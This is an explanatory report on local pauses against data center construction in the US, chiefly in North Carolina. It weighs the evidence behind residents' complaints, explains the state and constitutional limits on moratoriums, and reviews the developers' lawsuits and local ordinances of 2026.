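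*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that US data centers will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons of water in 2030 if they use water as intensively as in 2024. That would be only about 1 percent of public water systems' withdrawals. But data centers evaporate about 75 percent of the water they withdraw, compared with 12 percent for other users, so less of it returns for others to use.

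Peak use is the bigger problem for a town. Evaporative cooling needs the most water on the hottest days, when people also use more for lawns and other purposes. Han and colleagues found that a data center's highest daily use is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. A site that uses 60 million gallons a year averages about 164,000 gallons a day. At six times that average, it needs almost a million gallons on its peak day, and the utility must have pipes, pumps and treatment plants big enough to supply it. Large evaporative sites often peak above one million gallons a day, and some planned ones could reach eight million.

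Many water systems don't have enough to spare for a large data center. After a request for six million gallons a day for a data center in Newton County, Georgia, a water authority representative said, "we just don't have the water." In a Wisconsin town with less than two million gallons a day left, a developer's request for 1.2 million led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million. Such limits give water utilities a say in whether a project goes ahead, as in Ypsilanti.

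Technology companies reply that they pay for upgrades and are using less water. One has committed up to $400 million to public water systems for its Louisiana campuses. Han and colleagues estimate that cutting water use per unit of computing by 10 percent a year would reduce the new peak water capacity that data centers need by 2030 from 697–1,451 million gallons a day to 227–604 million. For comparison, New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons on an average day.

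Cooling a data center with less water usually takes more electricity. At the Louisiana campuses, evaporative cooling lowers electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling at the time of year when the grid is most strained. Dry cooling can also shift some water use to power plants, because many coal, gas and nuclear plants use water for cooling. That water may come from a different river or county, so it rarely comes up in local disputes. Residents have a strong case about water when a site plans evaporative cooling and the local water system is near capacity, and a much weaker one when the site uses dry cooling.

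### Noise

An increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Noise rules usually use A-weighted decibels, written dB(A), which count low-pitched sounds less because human ears are less sensitive to them. A-weighting subtracts about 19 decibels from a low hum at 100 hertz.

Data center neighbors most often complain about a low hum, typically a steady tone between about 70 and 140 hertz, according to *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026), a review by two Harvard researchers. Transformers hum at 120 hertz. A fan's pitch depends on its speed and number of blades, so a six-blade fan turning 1,180 times a minute produces a tone at 118 hertz. Consultants identified that tone in a recording from a data center near Williston, North Dakota.

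In the open, the sound level from a single machine drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles. At a Microsoft data center in Australia, a backup generator produced 75 to 77 dB(A) at one meter and 52 to 58 dB(A) at 20 to 60 meters. Low-pitched sound travels farther than high-pitched sound, and it bends around walls and enters houses more easily. A data center can therefore meet its legal limit and still disturb people indoors. In Loudoun County, Virginia, an official saw readings of 51 to 53 dB(A) at the edge of a resident's property, below the 55 dB(A) limit, while residents reported a hum and vibration.

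The noise measurements are poor. Bray and Dominici found reported levels from 39 to more than 70 dB(A), but many came from residents' own meters, and the distances and times varied. They found no peer-reviewed measurements of any named hyperscale site in the United States. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) compares a range of 40 to 59 decibels for nearby communities with a benchmark of 45 for road traffic at night. Because the readings are inconsistent, that comparison cannot show how many neighbors have a noise problem.

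Operators make use of the uncertainty about noise levels. The company at the Williston site dismissed residents' readings because their meters were uncalibrated. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the site is quiet, and companies rarely publish their own measurements. Noise can sometimes be fixed. At Amazon's data centers beside the Great Oak neighborhood in Prince William County, Virginia, new fans cut the level by about 10 dB(A), though some low tones remained. Residents put the cost at around $30 million.

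### Exhaust from generators and turbines

Diesel generators at most data centers run only during tests and power outages. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) puts their running time at 50 to 150 hours a year for each generator. Ten 2.5 MW generators, each tested for 100 hours a year, emit about 12 metric tons of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. A 100 MW site would need at least 40 such generators to back up its whole load, so testing them could emit around 48 metric tons a year. How much of that neighbors breathe depends on the wind, their distance from the site and whether the operator tests the generators on smoggy days.

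According to the same assessment, each generator may have 10,000 to 50,000 liters of diesel stored beside it. Leaks are infrequent but can contaminate soil and water, so the fears in St. Charles, where the proposed site was near the city's wells, had some basis.

Some developers don't wait for a grid connection and instead install gas turbines that run all day, which are a more serious source of pollution. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) links a pollution hotspot that crossed a state line to the turbines powering SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center. Satellites can detect nitrogen dioxide from a single large source, which helps because researchers have rarely measured pollution around data centers directly. The finding is only weak evidence about sites that use grid power and keep diesel generators for emergencies.

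### Farmland, jobs and taxes

The large sites that developers need are often farms, and land covered by a data center campus is unlikely to be farmed again. Nationally, the loss is small. Even if each of the roughly 1,500 data centers in development took 400 acres, which most won't, they would cover about 940 square miles, less than the land area of Rhode Island. But a single 400-acre campus can replace several of a township's farms and change the view for everyone nearby. Whether that matters more than the owner's right to sell is a political question.

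The complaint about jobs is largely correct because a hyperscale building needs few permanent workers. Construction employs more people, but those jobs end when the building opens.

Supporters put more weight on property tax. A data center can add a great deal of taxable property to a county without bringing many new children into its schools or cars onto its roads. But governments often give up other taxes to attract the project. Michigan exempts large data centers from its 6 percent sales and use tax, according to House (2025). The state gives up $60 million on $1 billion of exempt equipment, or $600,000 per permanent job if the site employs 100 people.

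If the same $1 billion of property were taxed locally at 1 percent a year, it would bring in $10 million annually. Matching the exemption would take six years of full payments, and longer as the equipment loses value or if the locality grants its own tax break. The state gives up the sales tax, while the county, township and schools collect most of the property tax, so a deal can be good for a county and bad for the state. Residents can't do this calculation for a real project while its terms are confidential.

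### Which complaints hold up best

The table ranks the complaints from the strongest evidence to the weakest. A local pause is most useful for complaints that depend on the site, because a county can change where a data center goes and how it operates. A county has little power over capacity prices that an auction sets across 13 states.

| Complaint | Evidence | How much it depends on the site |
|---|---|---|
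| Grid strain | Strong in PJM, where two auctions in a row fell well short of the reserve target | Partly; the shortage is regional, but weak local lines make it worse |
| Few permanent jobs | Strong for jobs after construction | Little |
| Higher bills | Strong in PJM since 2025; the best national study points the other way for 2015–2024 | Little; the region's power supply and the state's rate rules matter more |
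| Water | Strong for peak demand from evaporative cooling; weak for dry cooling | Heavily; it depends on the cooling system and the utility's spare capacity |
| Lost farmland | Clear where a campus replaces farms, but small nationally | Entirely |
| Exhaust | Good for turbines that run all day; mostly estimates for diesel testing | Heavily |
| Noise | Credible at several sites, but poorly measured | Heavily; distance, fans and cooling design matter most |
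| Tax breaks that cost more than they return | Unsettled, because the answer changes with each deal | Heavily; it depends on the state's exemptions and the local agreement |

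## What gives a local government the power to pause building, and what limits it?

A county or city can pause construction on private land only if its state has given it that power, and it must use the power in a way that state law and the US Constitution allow. Developers who challenge a pause can therefore argue that the local government lacked the power or skipped a required step, and they rarely need to prove residents wrong about water or noise.

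### From the state to the local ordinance

States, unlike the federal government, have a general power to pass laws that protect public health, safety and welfare, known as the *police power*. Each state has given part of this power to local governments through a zoning enabling act, the statute that authorizes local zoning. Most of these acts are based on a model that a federal advisory committee drafted in the 1920s. The local government then adopts its own zoning ordinance, and a pause temporarily suspends part of it. Bommarito explains that the pause is void if the state power, the enabling act or the local ordinance is missing.

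The US Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926). Under that decision, judges leave a zoning choice alone if reasonable people could disagree about whether it serves the public. A judge reviewing a data center pause asks only whether a reasonable council could have chosen it, not whether it was the best response.

Courts are stricter about whether the council had the power in the first place, especially under Dillon's Rule. Courts applying the rule, which the Iowa judge John Forrest Dillon set out in 1868, resolve any reasonable doubt about a local power against the locality. About 31 states use some form of it. Many of them also grant home rule to some kinds of local government but not others. In Michigan, for example, cities have home rule, while townships have only the powers the legislature has given them.

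Ohio's constitution similarly gives home rule to cities but not to counties or townships. Townships adopted many of Ohio's pauses, so much of the state's lead comes from governments with weaker authority. As of April 2026, no Ohio appeals court had ruled directly on whether a moratorium is valid.

### The two legal forms of a pause

An *interim zoning ordinance* temporarily removes a use from those allowed in a district, or freezes the zoning map. Because it changes the zoning, the locality must follow its state's process for zoning amendments, which usually includes a planning commission review, published notice, a public hearing and a formal vote.

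A *police power ordinance* regulates an activity, such as building data centers, rather than the use of land. It usually involves fewer steps, so a council can adopt it faster. But a court may decide the ordinance really regulates land use and strike it down because the council skipped the zoning procedure. A countywide halt on data center permits looks a lot like land-use regulation, so the slower zoning procedure is safer in most places.

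A moratorium can also be invalid because of how the council adopted it. In some states, a council can suspend an ordinance only by passing another ordinance. In 1993, South Carolina's Court of Appeals threw out a moratorium on building permits because the council had adopted it by a simple motion. Georgia's Supreme Court, however, held in 2001 that a temporary moratorium doesn't have to be an ordinance.

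### When a pause becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. The Supreme Court held in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) that the government must then pay for the time the regulation was in force, even if it has since repealed the regulation.

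Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that permanently removes all economically beneficial use of a property is automatically a taking. A data center pause is unlikely to meet that test because it is temporary and the owner can usually still farm the land or build something else on it.

Courts decide most other cases by weighing three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978):

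- **Economic impact:** how much the regulation costs the owner, measured against the value of the whole property.
- **Investment-backed expectations:** how far it upsets plans on which the owner had reasonably spent money. A developer with approved plans has a stronger claim than one who has only looked at a site.
- **Character of the government's action:** whether it is a general rule or one aimed at a particular owner.

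No single factor decides the case, and landowners usually lose.

The Supreme Court applied these rules to moratoriums in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had halted development around Lake Tahoe for about 32 months, under two successive moratoriums, while it wrote a regional plan. Landowners argued that they had lost all use of their land during those months, so the *Lucas* rule should apply to that period on its own. The Court rejected this argument 6–3. A property's value includes what the owner can do with it after the pause, so courts must look at the whole span of ownership.

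Suppose, for illustration, that a site is worth $10 million to a data center developer, and the money tied up in it could earn 8 percent a year elsewhere. A one-year delay would cost the owner about $740,000, or 7 percent of the site's value. A 32-month delay would cost about $1.9 million, or 19 percent. If the loss were measured only over the months of the pause, either delay would count as a total loss.

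Under the decision, a court could still find a 32-month pause to be a taking. The landowners had not pursued a *Penn Central* claim on appeal, so the Court did not decide whether one would have succeeded. The Court also said that a moratorium longer than a year may well deserve "special skepticism", though it declined to set a limit.

A moratorium's legality also depends on what officials do during the pause. In *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a moratorium must be in good faith and limited in duration, and that the locality must carry out its study promptly. A council that goes a year without hiring anyone or drafting anything loses its best defense against a legal challenge.

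Developers can also claim that a pause violates their rights to due process or equal protection. A government needs only a rational reason for a general pause on data centers, and their heavy use of power and water easily qualifies. An equal protection claim is stronger if a county approves one data center and then adopts a pause as soon as a second developer applies.

### What the states allow

At least 18 states have statutes that expressly allow some kind of temporary halt. The table compares six of them with four states where local governments have less authority or none. The North Carolina entry comes from the state's statute (North Carolina General Assembly, *Moratoria*), and the other entries come mainly from Bommarito.

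| State | First period | Longest total | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | As long as is reasonable for the problem | No fixed maximum | Public hearing and four written statements |
| California | 45 days | 2 years | Four-fifths vote and a finding of a "current and immediate threat" |
| Washington | 6 months, or 1 year with a work plan | No fixed maximum; renewable for 6 months at a time | Hearing within 60 days, and new findings for each renewal |
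| Minnesota | Up to 12 months | Usually 12 months, with limited extensions | A link to a planning study or comprehensive plan |
| Wisconsin | Up to 12 months | 18 months | Public hearing; the statute does not cover counties |
| Maine | 180 days | No fixed maximum; renewable for 180 days at a time | A shortage of public facilities or inadequate existing rules |
| Michigan | No moratorium statute | No appeals court has upheld more than 6 months | Depends on home rule or the state zoning act |
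| New Jersey | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | 6 months for a health danger | A health professional must certify the danger in writing |
| Pennsylvania | None | None | The state Supreme Court ruled against local moratoriums in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001) |
| Virginia | None | None | The state Supreme Court ruled against them in *Board of Supervisors v. Horne* (1975) |

A Minnesota city that pauses data centers can extend the pause by 120 days if it is waiting for certain outside reviews, or by a year if it had no comprehensive plan when it adopted the pause. Bommarito gives a maximum of about 30 months for the state, but that includes an 18-month extension the statute reserves for land affected by a city's plan for a municipal airport.

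North Carolina's four required statements are unusually specific. The local government must:

1. describe the problem, the alternatives it considered and why they were inadequate;
2. list the approvals it is suspending and explain how suspending them will help;
3. give an end date and explain why the pause needs to last that long;
4. set out what it will do during the pause, with a schedule.

A local government can extend a pause only if it has taken all the reasonable and feasible steps it promised and new facts justify more time. *Hit the Pause Button* (Lovelady, 2023), a University of North Carolina guide, says a typical reason for a pause is a high-impact industry that the local ordinance doesn't cover. Data centers fit that description well.

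California's requirement of an immediate threat is harder to meet. In 2019 a state appeals court held that inquiries and meetings with city staff did not amount to an immediate threat when no one had filed an application. A California city that acts before it receives an application may therefore have trouble justifying its pause, although acting early is safer in most other states.

Wisconsin's moratorium statute covers cities, villages and towns but not counties, so Manitowoc County, which adopted a moratorium in April, needs another source of authority.

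New Jersey's prohibition helps explain why Bommarito found no local pauses there in April. The New Jersey jurisdictions that GatherGov later counted could not legally adopt an ordinary one-year pause.

Virginia's court found that the state's zoning laws give local governments no express or implied power to pause development. Loudoun County concluded that it couldn't adopt a moratorium and spent more than a year changing its zoning instead. A state legislature can also remove local power over a particular industry, as West Virginia's did for certain data centers in 2025.

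### Vested rights

Indiana's test for vested rights is simply a complete application. North Carolina's statute instead lists several kinds of project that are exempt from a pause unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety:

- a project with a valid building permit;
- a project whose special use permit application the local government has accepted as complete;
- a project with an approved site-specific vesting plan, which locks in the rules for that site;
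- a project on which the developer has spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on an earlier valid approval;
- a subdivision plan that the local government accepted for review before it called the hearing on the moratorium.

Other complete applications have to wait, but when permit processing resumes, the developer can generally choose to have its application reviewed under the rules that were in force when it applied.

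### What the written pauses leave out

Bommarito analyzed 348 moratorium texts, 83 percent of them about data centers, and found that 58.9 percent don't define the use they restrict. A developer can then argue that its "colocation center" or cryptocurrency mine isn't a data center at all, or that the term is too vague to enforce. Without a definition, a moratorium could also apply to a hospital's server room. Lordstown, Ohio, avoided that problem by exempting server rooms under 500 square feet.

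Exemptions are missing from 77.3 percent of the texts. In North Carolina, the statute protects vested projects even if the local ordinance doesn't mention them. In a state without such a statute, a pause that appears to stop approved projects gives a developer a stronger claim that the government interfered with the developer's investment-backed expectations.

Among the 154 texts that give a duration in numbers, the median moratorium lasts 365 days. The Supreme Court has suggested more skepticism toward moratoriums that last longer than that. The median is also twice as long as any moratorium an appeals court in Michigan has upheld. About 8 percent of all the texts have no end date, which makes them the hardest to defend as temporary.

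Judges treat a council's findings, its written reasons for acting, as the main evidence of its purpose, but only 23.6 percent of the texts have detailed findings and 24.7 percent have none. Only 4.3 percent suspend the deadlines for deciding permit applications. If state law sets such a deadline, a developer may argue that officials broke the law by waiting.

These percentages probably overstate how badly local governments draft their moratoriums. The sample includes motions and meeting minutes, which may summarize an ordinance without reproducing its definitions or exemptions. When Bommarito expanded the sample from 98 texts to 348, the share with no findings rose from 14.3 to 24.7 percent, partly because the larger sample included more such documents.

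### Testing a one-page resolution

Suppose the commissioners of Pine County, an invented county in North Carolina, add a resolution to their agenda and pass it the same evening. It reads, "Because residents have raised serious concerns, the county will not accept or process any data center application until further notice." Three weeks earlier, county staff had accepted a developer's special use permit application as complete.

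| Test | What Pine County did | What North Carolina requires |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Passed a resolution | An ordinance |
| Findings | Mentioned "serious concerns" | All four written statements |
| Notice | Gave none | A public hearing with published notice |
| Vested rights | Stopped every application | An exemption for the completed special use application |
| End date | Wrote "until further notice" | A specific date, with reasons |

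The resolution fails all five tests. If the developer sued, the court would have to schedule an early hearing, and the county would have to prove that it had followed the required procedure. The county's best option would be to repeal the resolution and start again.

A better ordinance would define a data center, perhaps as a building used mainly to house servers and drawing more than 5 MW. It would explain that the zoning code has no noise or water rules for such a building and why the county couldn't add conditions to each permit instead. It would run for nine months, set dates for a draft code and a public hearing, and let the existing application proceed.

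The full hearing procedure takes time, and a developer can file an application while the county is advertising its hearing. North Carolina lets a county adopt a pause of up to 60 days after a hearing with only seven days' notice, but extending that pause requires the full procedure and new facts.

The outcome for Pine County would be different in other states. In Georgia, passing a resolution instead of an ordinance might not matter, but the developer could still claim vested rights. In Virginia, even an improved moratorium would fail because the county has no power to adopt one.

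### Developers' lawsuits in 2026

By August 2026, developers had begun suing local governments over pauses and bans. Some argued that officials had exceeded their authority, and others claimed violations of due process and equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* reported that developers in several federal suits alleged the pauses expressly targeted them.

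Hill County, Texas, was the first to back down. Its commissioners adopted a one-year pause by a 3–2 vote in May, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). A developer, RCM Hill, sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally lack zoning power. The threat of that claim led the commissioners to rescind the pause two weeks after adopting it. They voted unanimously to replace it with a checklist that developers must complete. County Judge Shane Brassell, who leads the commissioners, still called the pause a success and said the checklist was on firmer legal ground, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The company later dropped its suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale. No court ruled on whether the county had the authority to impose the pause.

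Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted a 12-month data center moratorium in February. Eco TIP West, which planned a 750 MW data center there on land zoned for heavy industry, claimed vested property rights under state law in its complaint against the county (Eco TIP, 2026). The company said it had already spent $11 million on the project, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). It also relied on a county zoning permit that described the project as a "use permitted by right".

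A state judge exempted the company from the pause, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. Chatham's ordinance was better drafted than most because it cited the state statute, explained the gap in the zoning code and set an end date. The pause still couldn't be applied to the company because the county had already issued a permit.

The

 central issue in the suit against Imperial County, California, is whether the county's findings support its moratorium. The developer of what would be the state's largest data center argues that community opposition alone doesn't amount to the immediate threat California requires. At a hearing on July 28, the judge pressed the county to identify the "irreparable harm" that justified the pause. WilmerHale's account of the hearing doesn't mention a ruling.

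Nashville has done better so far. A federal court largely dismissed a suit by the developer DC BLOX over the city's pause on data center permits, according to Akers, in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that this was partly because the company had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed. The judge dismissed the suit without prejudice, so the company can refile, and the decision does little to settle whether the pause is lawful.

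A lawsuit in Gibraltar, Michigan, could test that state's uncertain law on moratoriums. Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty sued the city in federal court in August, claiming that its pause had unlawfully halted their application (Petrus, 2026, *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project*). They want to build a 100 MW data center on a former steel mill site (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). The companies had already applied when the year-long pause stopped them, so the city faces questions about both the length of the pause and the companies' existing rights. There is no ruling on record.

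Some pauses fail before a developer sues. Forsyth County, North Carolina, rejected a proposed moratorium in the fall after the county attorney warned of possible legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). In Logan County, Illinois, the county board approved a 12-month pause in May, but the state's attorney declared it invalid, which allowed the board to consider a $5 billion data center as early as August (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).

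## How did North Carolina counties and towns use their pauses?

Chatham County's commissioners first discussed a data center pause in public on January 20, 2026, and adopted one 22 days later. Gates County, in the northeast of the state, had adopted a pause in December 2025. Chatham is part of the Triangle, the technology region around Raleigh and Durham, where about half a dozen other local governments adopted pauses by the end of August.

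### The hearing in Chatham County

Chatham's county manager suggested a pause of six to eight months, but the commissioners chose twelve. They approved it unanimously on February 11, immediately after a public hearing. Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026) describes the hearing from the point of view of the developer that sued. Twelve speakers supported the pause, mostly because of concerns about water, electricity, noise and the environment. Four opposed it, and three took no position.

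Three of the four opponents worked for or with Eco TIP. Its manager, Kirk Bradley, told the commissioners that six months would be enough to write new rules. The fourth opponent, Michael Smith, president of the county's economic development corporation, said that homes made up 90 percent of the county's tax base and that a data center would bring a $2 billion investment and $12 million in tax revenue. He also pointed out that the zoning code already kept data centers away from residential areas.

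Sarah Stevens, the area manager for the utility Duke Energy, said data centers pay the full cost of their service and lower other customers' bills by sharing fixed costs. Whether those bills fall depends on how much the utility has to spend on new equipment. Kyle Shipp, a construction professional, asked for a short pause because uncertainty could discourage other businesses from coming.

According to the complaint, the county manager told the commissioners in January that no active project would be affected. But the planning department had issued Eco TIP's zoning permit in October 2025. The company also filed a site plan application at 3:09 p.m. on the day of the vote.

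The year-long pause may have mattered less to Eco TIP than the rules that would follow it. Duke expected to have power for the project between 2028 and 2030, well after the pause was due to end. But the county planned to use the pause to stop allowing data centers by right in its heavy industrial district, so the company might have needed a permit that officials could refuse.

### The towns that acted next

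Canton, a mountain town, adopted a 12-month pause on the same day as Chatham, after inquiries about putting a data center or cryptocurrency mine on its former paper mill site. *North Carolina Moratoria* records three more municipal pauses before April. Kings Mountain voted 5–2 for a 182-day pause after many inquiries from developers, Brevard adopted a 90-day pause, and Boone voted 5–0 for a one-year pause at a meeting that nearly 100 residents attended.

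In Apex, the pause followed a fight over the New Hill Digital Campus, a proposed 190-acre data center. The developer had withdrawn the proposal after what INDY Week called a "raucous public discussion". Wendell and Clyde had no such project. At Clyde's hearing, speakers asked for longer-lasting measures, and an attorney said state law limits a pause to roughly a year, although the statute sets no fixed maximum.

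### Rowan and Orange counties

Rowan County's residents wanted to stop a particular project. The data center developer Edged Energy had bought land on Long Ferry Road for a 400-acre facility and had begun work there, according to Carolina Public Press (2026). Over 100 people came to the commissioners' meeting on April 20, and nearly 30 spoke against the project. The pause could not cover it because the Rowan County Board of Commissioners' *Legislative Hearing Notice* (2026) had already exempted seven parcels owned by EDC Charlotte LLC.

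WFAE reported that the commission's chairman, Greg Edds, told residents the work under way was preparation for a power substation, which could serve any kind of development. His explanation did little to reassure people who expected a data center on the site.

The board had to approve the pause again after its April 20 vote because one commissioner had left before that vote, according to a Salisbury Post summary on Ground News (2026). The county gives May 4 as the adoption date.

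Rowan's ordinance requires the board to study the benefits and impacts of data centers, and the board has done at least some of that work. It scheduled a hearing on July 20 for residents to propose standards, then a presentation by industry experts on August 17 covering topics such as economic benefits, energy use and noise reduction. The Rowan County Board of Commissioners' *Notice of Expert Presentation* (2026) allowed no public comment on the presentation, but residents could speak during the meeting's general comment period.

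The county's pause did not block data centers in Salisbury, the county seat. On June 2, at a developer's request, the city council changed its code to let companies apply to build them, with limits on size, noise and water use. Flexential plans to operate one there.

Orange County had no large data centers and no project to stop. Its commissioners asked for a staff study on March 5, received it on March 17 and voted 6–0 for a one-year pause on April 21, with one member absent. Everyone who spoke at the hearing supported it, according to WFAE (2026). The pause covers "large-scale" data centers, but Orange County's announcement (2026) gives no size threshold.

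The county attorney, John Roberts, told the board that a lack of water limited where a large data center could go. He was more worried that the development code didn't mention data centers, so staff would have no standards for reviewing an application. Emily Sutton, who runs the conservation group Haw River Assembly, told Chapelboro that North Carolina doesn't require permits to withdraw water from rivers and lakes. If she is right, zoning is one of the few ways a county can influence a data center's water use.

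### Apex's ordinance and the state's four requirements

In its published ordinance, the Town of Apex (2026) tries to meet each of the state statute's requirements for such pauses. The ordinance took effect on April 28, two weeks after the vote. It has no size threshold, but it exempts server rooms that only support a hospital, bank, school or similar use on the same site.

| What state law requires | What Apex wrote | Does it comply? |
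|---|---|---|
| The problem, the alternatives considered and why they were inadequate | Data centers use considerable electricity and water and can cause pollution and noise. The town "looked at alternative solutions to a moratorium but found none". | Partly. The only alternative it discusses is allowing data centers without restrictions. |
| The approvals on hold and how stopping them will help | The title mentions "permitting", but there is no separate statement on approvals. | Poorly. |
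| An end date and the reason for the length | April 27, 2027, or earlier if new rules are ready. Staff and an advisory board need 12 months to study and draft them. | Mostly, though it doesn't explain why six or nine months would be too short. |
| The planned work and a schedule | Study the impacts, look at other places' rules, draft amendments and seek public input. | Partly. It lists the work but gives no dates for it. |

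Other local governments were clearer about which applications they paused and how they would use the time. The Town of Hillsborough (2026) expressly paused all applications for data center development approvals. Gates County's *Data Center Moratorium* sets aside the first four months for a study with utilities and the University of North Carolina's School of Government, and months four to six for drafting rules on setbacks, noise and location.

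Apex appears to have borrowed from Chatham, whose ordinance has the same sentence about finding no alternatives. Eco TIP challenged that sentence in its lawsuit, nine days after Apex adopted the same wording. The criticism is fair, because a county could, for example, change its approval process without a pause. The company's claim that Chatham had paused "new zoning regulation[s]" instead of development approvals is weaker, because those words describe when the pause ends in the sentence it quoted.

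A developer could use the same weaknesses against Apex, but with no project pending there, none has an obvious reason to sue.

### Charlotte and Durham

Charlotte, the state's largest city, unanimously adopted a 150-day pause on June 8, but two data centers planned in the east of the city could go ahead. The city set aside 75 days for research and 75 for proposing and adopting new rules. This schedule was ambitious, since Chatham's staff had allowed six to eight months for the amendment process alone. Eco TIP, however, argued that 90 days was enough.

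Charlotte did not finish its rules in time. On October 26, ten days before the pause was due to end, the council extended it to October 18, 2027, at the latest, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The pause could last 497 days in total, more than three times its original length. The city had worked with the World Resources Institute, a research organization, on a report about the impacts of data centers, and had held six public engagement sessions. But its task force hadn't finished its recommendations, and the city still planned to bring in a consultant to help write the rules. If a developer challenged the extension, the city would have to show that new facts, and not just unfinished work, justified it.

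Hillsborough, a town of just under 10,000 people in Orange County, also began with a short pause of 60 days, starting on May 28. Nobody spoke at the hearing, Mayor Mark Bell said, and no developer had asked to build there. On June 22 the town board held another hearing and adopted a yearlong pause, according to the Town of Hillsborough's *Town Board Meeting Summary* (2026).

By early June, the city of Durham had adopted a pause that runs until May 2027. Durham County followed on August 24 with a nine-month pause that ends at about the same time. More than 60 people spoke at the county's hearing. *Durham County Pauses Hyperscale Data Centers* (Platt, 2026) reports that a farmer who had struggled through the recent drought said she didn't want to compete with data centers for land.

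The main dispute in Durham County was over an exemption for data centers below 100,000 square feet. Jones (2026), in *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*, explains that the commissioners didn't want to hold back companies with smaller data centers, especially in and around Research Triangle Park, a large business campus. The county already has an estimated 15 to 20 data centers, most of them small or built for one company's own use. The foundation that runs the park asked the board to keep the exemption, but many residents asked for its removal.

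Haw River Assembly's *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption* argues that floor area is a poor guide to water use, which depends more on how much power a data center draws. The objection is sound because a small building packed with AI servers can use more power than a larger one with older equipment. But the exemption may be narrower than the article suggests, since it mentions only the size limit. WFAE's *Durham County joins a growing list of areas* (2026) reported that an exempt data center must also use closed-loop cooling and have no diesel backup generators, which would rule out many small sites.

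The vote was 4–1. Commissioner Nida Allam voted no because she opposed the exemption. County staff expected to have draft rules by December and hoped to have final ones in place by May 2027.

Harnett County also adopted a pause in May, followed by Davie County in July and Cary in August. Cary's lasts 18 months, longer than any of the April pauses. Raleigh has a six-month pause that ends on April 6, 2027. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Carolina Public Press that such pauses signal that an area is "closed for business", and not only to data centers.

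### Where the April pauses stand

None of North Carolina's April pauses had reached its end date by early December 2026, and no replacement rules are on record for any of them. The table includes Chatham for comparison. The end dates for Clyde, Rowan and Swain are calculated from each pause's adoption date and length.

| Place | What prompted the pause | Known exemptions | Status in early December 2026 |
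|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham County | Interest in a large data center at Eco TIP's site | Eco TIP, by court order | Appears to remain in force for others until February 11, 2027 |
| Wendell | No definition of data centers in the code | None on record | Due to end December 31, 2026; no extension on record |
| Apex | The withdrawn New Hill proposal | Server rooms that support another use on the site | In force until April 27, 2027 |
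| Clyde | Concern about data centers in the region | None on record | Due to end in mid-April 2027 |
| Rowan County | The Long Ferry Road project | Seven parcels, including the project's land | Due to end in early May 2027 |
| Orange County | No standards in the code | Data centers that aren't "large-scale" | In force until April 2027 |
| Swain County | Concern about water, power and noise; about 140 people attended a March meeting | None on record | Due to end in late April 2027 |
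| Watauga County | Concern in the region after Boone's pause | Not applicable | No adoption on record |

Rowan County, Kentucky, also approved a two-year pause around the start of September (Barber, 2026, *Rowan County approves two-year data center moratorium ahead of potential projects*). That pause is unrelated to the one in North Carolina.

### What a county can do when the pause ends

North Carolina's restriction on *down-zoning* may limit the rules that come out of these pauses. A local government needs the written consent of every affected owner to reduce a property's permitted uses or allowed development density. Chatham's code already allowed data centers by right on some land, so owners there could argue that ending by-right approval requires their consent. Eco TIP made that argument and claimed that even a pause adopted to end by-right approval was illegal.

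Orange County and Apex may have more freedom because their codes didn't list data centers as a use. A developer could still argue that a data center fits a broader category the code allows.

Before Forsyth County rejected a pause, its staff said that data centers were already allowed by right in many nonresidential districts and that the down-zoning law restricted some new limits (Montgomery, 2026, *After rejecting one data center, Forsyth County confronts a harder question*).

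Other places wrote rules without a pause. Sanford and Lee County updated theirs after warning that a pause would create a "legal quagmire". In October, after hours of debate, Davidson County's commissioners also chose stricter rules over a pause (Laissle 2026, *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium*). These cases weaken the common claim in pause ordinances that there is no alternative. Without a pause, though, a developer may apply before the new rules are ready.

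### Bills in the state legislature

House Bill 1189 would impose a two-year statewide pause on data centers designed to draw 100 MW or more. It would stop both state agencies and local governments from approving them, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for H 1189 (2025-2026)*. House leaders sent the bill to the rules committee on May 5, and there is no later action on record.

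Senate Bill 730, the Ratepayer Protection Act, got further, passing the House 69–44 on June 3 with only two Democrats in favor (Skibell, 2026, *Stringent data center bill clears North Carolina state House*). The bill would also help coal plants stay open and order a study that could lead the state to abandon its 2050 carbon-neutrality target.

For large data centers, the bill would require closed-loop cooling and a study of noise within 500 feet of the property line. It would also stop local governments from offering them tax breaks and other incentives, according to WFAE's *NC House advances bill addressing data center development, mandating new nuclear plant* (2026).

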